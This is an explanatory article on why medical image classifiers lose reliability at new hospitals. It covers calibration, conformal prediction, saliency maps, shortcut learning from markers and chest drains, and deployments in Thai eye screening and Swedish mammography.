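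The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by a number *T* before the softmax step. If two labels have scores of 4 and 1, the first gets a probability of 95% without scaling and 82% with *T* = 2. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled images, but that value isn't guaranteed to suit images from elsewhere.

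Ovadia and colleagues (2019) made this problem widely known in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which found that calibration got worse as images differed more from the training data, even after temperature scaling on ordinary images. Much of the later work used photographs with artificial noise or blur, and its results may not predict well what happens when a model is used at a different hospital.

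In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied more realistic changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with images including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining and photographs of the retina from different places. Classifiers built on a large pretrained model, such as CLIP, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging the answers of several networks also helped. Some methods designed for shifts did not clearly beat simpler ones.

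For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated pictures, such as close-ups of textures, to the images used for the correction. This probably works by lowering confidence in general, which would also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues often saw calibration get worse on familiar images when it improved on shifted ones.

Newer models seem to stay better calibrated under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the calibration of older models got much worse, while that of newer ones stayed stable and sometimes improved. Calibration can improve if a model was underconfident to begin with. If its confidence stays at 80% while its accuracy falls from 90% on familiar images to 80% on shifted ones, its calibration becomes perfect. So a model can be well calibrated under shift even though it has become less accurate.

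### Spotting unfamiliar images

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, even when an image belongs to none of them, so some systems add a separate detector for images unlike those in training. A common design compares the network's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of the training images, and issues a warning if even the nearest ones are far away. Other detectors use the size of the raw scores before softmax, because softmax keeps only the differences between them.

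A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar image, such as a bus in front of an unusual building. It is more dangerous when the classifier is wrong about an image that the detector treats as familiar. This can happen when the detector uses the classifier's own internal representation of the image. If the network represents an overturned bus in much the same way as a snowplough, the detector finds many close neighbours and gives no warning.

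When unfamiliar images are rare, a detector can also raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises about 58 alarms, of which only 8 are real. People who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A classifier abstains when it passes a case to a person instead of answering. The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence is low. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, which calibration does not guarantee. A classifier that assigns 70% confidence to every image and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a person can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

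In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this on chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on images from new NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made up to 12 decisions per image, each on whether to flag a finding such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

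Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. The researchers measured confidence by how far a score exceeded the threshold for a flag. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of wrong ones by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, that share fell from 56.6% to 42.1%.

That network raised 1,160 flags in Hanoi, of which 656 were wrong and 504 right. The more confident half contains about 244 wrong flags and 336 right ones, which leaves about 412 wrong and 168 right in the other half. Those 168 are a third of all the real findings the network flagged. A radiologist who checks the less confident half can still catch them, but has 580 more flags to review. If the software hides that half instead, it hides those findings too.

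Abstaining on flags also does nothing for patients whose disease the network fails to flag. With thresholds that Chapagai and colleagues had tuned at NIH, the convolutional network flagged 42.4% of patients with fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still tended to give these Stanford patients higher scores than the others, so a lower threshold could have caught many of them. Chapagai and colleagues recommend tuning thresholds on a local sample before use. A fixed confidence limit for abstention may also need local tuning, because a hospital has to see a batch of its own cases before it can tell what counts as "the more confident half".

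### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee on how often the set will contain the right one. An image that is hard to classify should get several labels, which is a sign that a person should review it.

The promise comes from a set of labelled calibration images that the network did not train on. Suppose there are nine of them, and the confidence that the network gave to the correct label was

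0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10

To include the correct label at least 80% of the time, the method uses the eighth value, 0.40, as its cutoff. For each new image, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.40. If the new image comes from the same source, the confidence of its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in the ranking. The set misses the correct label only if that confidence falls in one of the two places below 0.40, so the chance of a miss is at most 2 in 10.

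In general, with *n* calibration images and a permitted error rate α, the limit is the *k*th highest value, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This works for any network, however badly calibrated. It assumes only that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change of camera, hospital or typical viewpoint breaks this assumption.

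For example, take a program that names vehicles from street photographs, and suppose that 95% of its calibration photographs show upright vehicles and 5% show vehicles lying on their sides. The sets contain the right label for 92% of the upright vehicles and 52% of the others. Overall coverage is

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

so the promise of 90% holds. The owner then moves the program to a scrapyard, where half the vehicles lie on their sides:

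0.50 × 92% + 0.50 × 52% = 72%

The error rate has risen from 10% to 28%, although the network and the limit are unchanged. The method does not detect this rise. The sets might grow larger, but if the network confidently classifies an overturned bus as a snowplough, the set contains only "snowplough".

The 90% is an average over all cases, which is a problem even without any shift. In the original street photographs, the program already missed nearly half of the overturned vehicles. With enough labelled photographs of overturned vehicles, the owner could fix both problems by setting a separate limit for those vehicles. This works only if someone has thought of that kind of case beforehand and the program can recognise when a vehicle is overturned.

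### Do heatmaps reveal a classifier's errors?

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts most affected the classifier's answer. Many people hope these maps will expose errors. If a classifier's answer is pneumonia but the map highlights a metal marker in the corner of the image, a doctor would have reason to distrust the answer. The main question in the study by Chapagai and colleagues was whether this works at a new hospital.

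They turned each heatmap into a single number:

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5. A value of 1 means that the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be. The researchers then asked how often a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one, when one picks one of each at random. A useless measure gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. These are the results for the convolutional network:

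| Measure | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the heatmap | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence (margin over the threshold) | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Heatmaps were no better than chance at two of the three sites, and worse than confidence at all three. For the transformer, enrichment stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. Combining enrichment with confidence did not help. The researchers fitted the combination at NIH, as a developer would before release, and ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

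In Hanoi, adding the heatmap lowered the convolutional network's error-detection score by 0.023. At NIH, flags with more heat on the chest had been slightly more likely to be wrong, after adjusting for confidence, so the combination treated such heat as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more heat on the chest were less likely to be wrong. Much of this reversal probably comes from the different mix of findings at the two sites, since within single findings enrichment was close to chance at both.

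Heatmaps fail as a warning partly because a false alarm usually has its evidence in the chest too. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1, whether they were right or wrong. There is also a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. Many convolutional networks, including this one, end by averaging their responses over all positions and taking a weighted sum. For these networks, the full heatmap from Grad-CAM, a common method, satisfies

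sum of the heat over all positions = (number of positions) × (score − a constant)

before the method discards negative values. The map therefore shows where the evidence behind the score lies, but adds no evidence of its own. Two other ways of making heatmaps, LIME and SHAP, also failed to give a reliable warning.

The heatmaps were also often wrong about location. At Stanford, the hottest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how doctors use the maps, and enrichment is a coarse measure. A skilled radiologist could still get something from the maps that isn't captured by a single number, and might notice, for example, that the heat lies on the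 wrong part of a lung.

Adding enrichment clearly helped only when the researchers refitted the combination with labelled cases from each new hospital. It then improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 for both networks at Stanford and for the convolutional network in Hanoi. But the researchers suggest that a hospital would do better to use those cases to retune the thresholds and confidence scores.

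## How does the same brittleness show up in medical images?

Classifiers for medical images often lose accuracy at new hospitals, because they rely partly on signs of where, how or why someone took the image. Such signs include a hospital's text markers, the make of the scanner, and a tube inserted as treatment. There is strong evidence that changes of context and equipment reduce accuracy, but few researchers have tested viewing angle by itself.

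| Change | Everyday photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Camera position, pose of the object | Patient's position, direction of the X-ray beam, angle of an ultrasound probe, framing of a skin photograph |
| Context | Background, neighbouring objects | Text and metal markers, tubes, rulers, surgical ink |
| Equipment | Camera | Scanner, image-processing software, stain on a tissue slide |
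| Population | Other kinds of lorry or chair | Patients of another age or skin type, or with milder disease |

In hospitals, viewing angle and context often change together, depending on how ill the patient is. Someone too weak to stand has a chest X-ray in bed with a portable machine, and is also more likely to have pneumonia than someone who walks in for a check-up. A classifier can therefore learn to treat signs of a portable machine as signs of pneumonia.

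### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Medical studies usually report a classifier's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

A classifier can get a respectable AUC without detecting any disease. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 images, and 40% of the images from hospital A show the disease but only 2% of those from hospital B do. A classifier that only recognizes which hospital an image came from would get an AUC of about 0.79.

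| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Without it | 600 | 980 | 1,580 |

A model that detects only the hospital gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. A random patient with the disease comes from A with probability 400/420, or 0.952. A random patient without it comes from B with probability 980/1,580, or 0.620. So the patient with the disease gets the higher score with probability 0.952 × 0.620 = 0.59. The scores tie when both patients come from the same hospital, which has a probability of 0.39, so

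AUC = 0.59 + 0.39/2 ≈ 0.79

Within either hospital, both images in every pair get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. Testing on a held-out random tenth of the pooled images would not reveal the problem, because that tenth would contain the same difference between the hospitals.

Real hospitals can differ even more. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Ranking the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

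They then trained convolutional networks on one or both of these hospitals.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images. But within each hospital it ranked patients about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone, so most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. The pooled test therefore overstated how well the network ranked patients within a hospital. Training on pooled images did no visible harm in Indiana, where this network had the highest AUC of the three.

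A network with an AUC of 0.815 can also raise many false alarms, which makes it less useful than the score sounds. When the threshold was set to catch at least 95% of the Indiana cases, the network flagged 38 of the 39 patients with pneumonia and about 2,900 patients without it.

#### Does the network use what it can recognise?

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. When they divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Painting over the metal marker in the corner would therefore leave many other clues to the hospital.

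Using data from a single hospital does not remove such clues either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used portable machines from different makers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among ward patients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only when they looked through the images.

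A network that can recognise which hospital an image came from may not use that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues made training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below shows the results of applying the two-hospital arithmetic to their rates.

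| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the networks did better on the pooled test but not in Indiana. Little else differed between the training sets, so this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Whether their accuracy in Indiana fell is less certain, because there were only 39 cases there and the margins of error overlap.

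Part of the original difference between hospitals came from labelling, and a network can learn a difference in labelling as easily as a difference in disease. The software that processed Mount Sinai's written reports marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

### COVID-19: when each diagnosis has its own source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers had images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other people from another. This is like the two-hospital example with 100% disease at one hospital and 0% at the other. A model that only distinguishes the two sources gets a perfect AUC of 1 on such data.

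According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, most published papers took their non-COVID images from a collection of chest X-rays of children aged one to five. A network trained to distinguish these from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 could succeed by relying on the size of the skeleton.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied the problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They used methods that show which parts of an image matter to a network, and networks that generate altered images. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) summarises their work as showing that systems with high scores often relied on shortcuts.

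Cropping an image to the chest removes many of the text markers, but some of the problem can remain. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, cropped all their X-rays this way and trained a model to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using only 509 images from one regional hospital network in Spain. The model's AUC averaged 0.886 on new images from that hospital network and 0.827 on 849 images from the United States and Germany.

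Adding random noise to the training images raised the external AUC to 0.879 and lowered the internal one to 0.858. The noise may have hidden faint traces of the equipment. But when Mai and Hall took the COVID-19 and pneumonia images from different hospital networks, a large gap between internal and external results remained, even with the noise. In those training sets, an image's source again indicated its diagnosis, and a little noise was evidently not enough to hide the source.

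### Signs that doctors leave behind

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, while the collapse can be subtle. A classifier can therefore score well by finding patients doctors have already diagnosed and treated.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on NIH images and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without chest drains. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not.

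| | AUC | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

Drains were present in 80% of the positive test images, so the overall figure mostly reflects performance on treated patients. A warning would matter most for untreated patients, because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment.

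The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If both groups were compared with the same images of other patients, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91, not the reported 0.87. The gap between the two groups is too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found worse results without drains, both on NIH images and on Stanford's CheXpert collection.

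Testing at a new hospital may not reveal this shortcut, because doctors everywhere use chest drains. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on common medical practice could work equally well at every hospital and still be of little clinical use. An emergency department would need the model for patients who don't yet have a drain.

#### Groups hidden inside one label

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for groups of cases that differ in important ways but share one label. A network can have a high error rate on such a group even if it has not learned a shortcut. One network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The test included 38 subtle fractures out of 643, so missing about four of them had little effect on the overall rate.

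Clustering software can sometimes help find these groups. The researchers clustered the network's internal descriptions of the collapsed-lung images and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, which would have pointed an investigator towards the cause. The same method found nothing useful in a collection of limb X-rays, although the errors there were concentrated on worn joints.

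#### Ink around moles

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole before removing it. If a training collection contains more ink beside melanomas than beside harmless moles, a network can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested this effect on a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each of 130 lesions, and the ink was gentian violet, a standard surgical dye.

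Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reported that ink on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores and caused significantly more false alarms on harmless moles. The likely harm from these errors is an unnecessary operation, whereas reliance on chest drains leads to missed disease. A clinic can reduce the risk from ink by taking the photograph before anyone draws on the skin. It has no similar fix for drains, because the patients who most need the classifier are those without a drain.

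### Can training remove a known shortcut?

If developers know which clue is misleading, they can train a network to keep it separate from the diagnosis. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several ways to do this. In one test, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, and the misleading clue was the patient's sex. The researchers selected the training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them.

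The simplest remedy, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often. Other methods change the network itself. In most of them the network describes each image with four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting sex, and training lowers

average penalty for wrong answers about disease and sex + λ × dependence between the two pairs of numbers

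The dependence is zero if knowing one pair doesn't help predict the other. One method, distance correlation, tests whether images that lie far apart on the first pair also tend to lie far apart on the second. Another trains a small additional network to estimate how much information the pairs share. An adversarial method instead uses a single description and penalises the network whenever a second classifier can predict the patient's sex from it.

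The table gives the AUC for detecting fluid when sex was unrelated to the diagnosis and when the training pattern was reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from the numbers meant to represent the disease. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Training | AUC, sex unrelated | AUC, pattern reversed | Sex recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
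| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Estimated shared information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

A model that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.05 on the reversed images, so even the ordinary network had learned something about the disease. Rebalancing alone restored nearly all the lost performance. The methods in the last two rows removed more information about sex than rebalancing did, but this barely improved diagnosis on these X-rays. Their advantage was clearer on eye scans where the misleading clue was an artificial filter. On the reversed eye scans, combining distance correlation with rebalancing gave an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

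A 95% match is an extreme case. In a third test, with handwritten digits, the methods gave no substantial benefit unless the match was above 85%. All of the methods also require someone to have identified the misleading clue and recorded it for every training image.

#### Clues that nobody recorded

Hospital records seldom list everything that affects an image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that errors often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups that don't match the information available to developers. A record may contain the patient's age, for example, but not the software that sharpened the X-ray.

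Automatic searches can miss some of these groups, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training encourages a network to discard details that don't matter to the label, such as the exact level of noise. If a certain noise level causes errors, the affected images may then be scattered across the network's internal descriptions instead of forming a cluster. Chest drains were easier to find because the network had learned to respond to them. The paper adds that detectors for unfamiliar images can miss subtle changes in how a machine took the picture.

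Networks can tell a patient's sex or race from brain scans, although doctors generally can't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a diagnostic network relies on such hidden clues. The method divides images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each of three networks: the diagnostic network being tested, one that predicts the patient's sex, and one that makes the same diagnosis but was trained on a balanced set of patients. If the tested network's ranking resembles the sex-predicting network's ranking more closely than the balanced network's does, the tested network may be using sex as a shortcut.

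This evidence is correlational, since a network might use the same region for another reason. The method also still requires a record of each patient's sex, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to see the clue in the image.

### Medical vision-language models

MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays, learned from X-rays and medical text matched by the medical concepts they share, so it could use images that had no report of their own. One might expect such broad training to reduce its reliance on drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues tested this in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) by keeping MedCLIP's image network fixed and attaching 17 small classifiers at successive depths.

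The final classifier detected collapsed lungs in NIH images with an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in 2019, but the two are probably not comparable, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without a collapsed lung by whether they had a drain. If everyone in a comparison has a drain, the drain can't help a model tell who has a collapsed lung, so a model could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap.

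Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that networks respond to small local objects in their later layers and to noise across the whole image in earlier ones. Among the classifiers at different depths of MedCLIP, only those in the later layers differed in confidence between images with and without drains, as one would expect if the model responds to the drain as an object. But the researchers measured confidence as the distance of the score from 0.5, so this doesn't show whether a drain moved the score towards disease or away from it.

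The labels are another weakness. For patients without a collapsed lung, a program had labelled each image as showing a drain or not. Pedersen and colleagues checked five of these images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". A Spanish collection they used included an X-ray of a skull, labelled with lung diseases. MedCLIP was also miscalibrated to some degree in all their tests. They cite an earlier comparison in which six CLIP-type models all did better on X-rays with drains, so the evidence that models rely on drains does not come from this one test alone.

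#### Tissue slides and general chat models

Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue slides and then used as the basis for many different classifiers. Because laboratories use different stains and scanners, a foundation model's description of each slide could contain information that identifies the hospital, which would then be available to every classifier built on the model. A developer can check for this by training a small classifier to identify the hospital from those descriptions. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the developer would still need a test like the one with engineered pneumonia rates to find out whether a cancer classifier uses it. The risk is real for tissue slides in general, since Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals poorly predicted accuracy at new ones.

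General chat models have had mixed results on medical images. The review *Revolutionizing dermatopathology using AI in skin diagnostics* describes a test in which GPT-4 correctly identified 74% of diseased skin tissue samples but only 36% of those without disease. A program that labelled 74% of the images diseased at random would be right on 26% of the samples without disease, only ten points below GPT-4. GPT-4's performance also depended heavily on how an expert worded the question.

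GPT-4 is now several generations old, and this test measured general accuracy. To measure brittleness, a tester would need to compare a model's answers on the same tissue with different stains, or on the same X-ray with and without a text marker. Saxena and colleagues found that mild distortion of everyday pictures did more harm than strong darkening, which suggests that such a test should include changes a doctor would hardly notice.

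### Where classifiers held up at new hospitals

Medical classifiers don't always get worse at a new hospital. In Zech and colleagues' study, the two networks trained on data from a single hospital each did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from their own hospital (0.725 against 0.750, and 0.756 against 0.802). The Indiana test had so few cases that it could have missed a moderate drop. But both networks did clearly worse at the other large hospital, so a single external test can be falsely reassuring.

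Other studies report small losses. The AUC of a pneumonia classifier in *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* fell from 0.9949 to 0.9835 on a second group of patients. The classifier had to distinguish pneumonia from normal lungs, which is easier than distinguishing it from everything else that can make a lung look cloudy. *Development and validation of an abnormality-derived deep-learning diagnostic system* tested a system for several lung diseases at a hospital with different machines and poorer images. The AUC there was 0.882 for CT scans and 0.841 for X-rays.

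A change of scanner can be harmless if the training data cover both machines evenly. In the Spanish collection, Pedersen and colleagues found that the AUC for detecting enlarged hearts was 0.917 on one maker's X-rays and 0.893 on another's. Each maker had supplied about half the training images, with a similar share of enlarged hearts, so knowing the maker would not have helped the model predict which hearts were enlarged.

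Published results probably overstate how well these models work, because many developers never test them at another hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a 2026 review of work on fungal skin infections, found that only one of 33 studies had complete external validation. Two of the algorithms it covers did worse on new populations, and one AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.75.

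### How much is known about viewing angle?

Changing the direction of an X-ray can change the evidence for a disease, even though the patient is the same. An X-ray image is a kind of shadow, and the parts of the body further from the detector look larger:

magnification = (distance from X-ray source to detector) / (distance from source to body part)

A patient who can stand usually presses their chest against the detector, with the X-ray source behind them. A patient in bed lies with their back on the detector, and the source is above them and often closer. Suppose the chest is 24 cm thick and the heart is 8 cm from the front. If the source is 180 cm from the detector for the standing patient and 100 cm for the one in bed, the heart appears 5% larger than it is when standing and 19% larger in bed. The ribcage, which is widest halfway through the body, appears 7% larger when standing and 14%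 larger in bed. A heart that is really 48% as wide as the chest then measures 47% in the standing X-ray and just over 50% in the one taken in bed, and doctors commonly call a heart enlarged above 50%.

A classifier has to account for the direction of the beam to judge this heart correctly. But that direction also shows that the patient was too ill to stand, so it is hard to remove the shortcut without removing information the classifier needs.

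The main X-ray experiments provide little evidence about larger changes in viewing angle, because the researchers excluded them. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to discard images taken from the side, and Pedersen and colleagues also removed side views. Müller and Berens used only frontal images, as did Mai and Hall. These choices were sensible for studying other causes of brittleness, but we cannot infer from the results how a classifier copes with a patient lying at an awkward angle.

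Skin photographs provide the most direct evidence. Young and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent answers for some lesions photographed from different angles and at different magnifications, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of angle. They also altered single photographs by rotating them, flipping them, or changing the brightness and contrast. Depending on the collection, 6.5% to 22% of lesions got a wrong answer on at least one version. Rotating a picture is equivalent to rolling the camera, and because a mole has no right way up, this should never change the diagnosis.

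The networks had trained on pictures altered in these same ways, but that training had not been enough to make their answers consistent. Averaging a network's answers over several altered copies of each test picture did not improve its AUC either. Most changes in score were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points, but a small change can change the answer when the score is close to the threshold. One collection had a threshold of 20.9%, so a lesion whose score rose from 20% to 22% would go from "harmless" to "melanoma". Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from forcing a yes-or-no answer on borderline cases, and a clinic could reduce it by sending those cases to a doctor.

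The network was overconfident on the same photographs, which came from a service where doctors diagnose skin conditions remotely. Its confidence scores implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but it was right on only 77.2% of them.

Ultrasound may be more sensitive to angle than X-rays or skin photographs, because tilting the probe shows a different slice of the body. None of the experiments above varied the probe's angle. This would be fairly easy to test, since an examiner can safely sweep the probe over the same patient many times and record where the classifier's answer changes. Repeating X-rays from many angles would expose patients to unnecessary radiation, but software can use an existing CT scan to simulate X-rays from any direction.

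## What has happened where image-recognition systems are in use?

Image classifiers have helped radiologists find more cancers in breast screening without noticeably more false alarms, both in a randomised trial of over 100,000 women and in routine use. An eye-screening system in Thailand diagnosed disease accurately but rejected about a fifth of the photographs from its first clinics. Cars with automated driving features have hit stopped vehicles and a pedestrian at high speed. Recognition errors contributed to some of these crashes, but investigators have also blamed inattentive drivers and poor system design.

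### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only around 200 retina specialists, so Google offered clinics there a classifier for detecting this damage in photographs of the eye.

The early results were very good. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a deep-learning classifier on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The classifier found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for human graders, and raised slightly more false alarms. But the test left out photographs that were too dark or blurred to grade.

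Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system in eleven Thai clinics. The software rejected photographs below a set quality without grading them, which excluded 393 of 1,838 (21%) in the first six months. Most of the clinics had no room the nurses could darken, which made the retina harder to photograph because pupils open wider in the dark.

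When the software refused a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease in it. If each patient had one photograph per eye, a 21% refusal rate would affect between 21% of patients (if both photographs were always refused together) and 43% (if they never were). Refusing a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but it may force patients to travel and take time off work.

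*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study in Thailand, found that the classifier also worked well on new patients. Clinics used it on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, while specialists checked every image as a precaution. It correctly judged whether patients had sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases. It found 91.4% of the patients who had it, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and its false-alarm rate was about the same as theirs.

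The clinics referred 31.5% of these patients, but that figure includes people with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight, so it does not show how many had retinal disease. A commentary on this work, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists possible benefits that the study did not prove, such as patients being more likely to go to their referral appointment if they get an immediate result.

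### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The strongest evidence of success comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the trial's AI group, software gave each woman's mammograms a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

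Giving two readings only to women who scored 10, and one to everyone else, reduced the number of readings by 44%. If one woman in ten scores 10, the average falls from 2 readings per woman to 1.1, a saving of 45%. No woman received a result from the software alone.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, so counting interval cancers is a good way to test whether a new screening method misses more disease. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

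| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers with AI, a difference too large to be chance. The fall in interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as a 12% reduction, while Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* more cautiously calls the two groups' numbers comparable. The groups differed by only 11 cases, and with 175 interval cancers in total, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 (the square root of 175). The data are consistent with anything from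 a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was worse than two readers by more than a set margin, and found that it was not.

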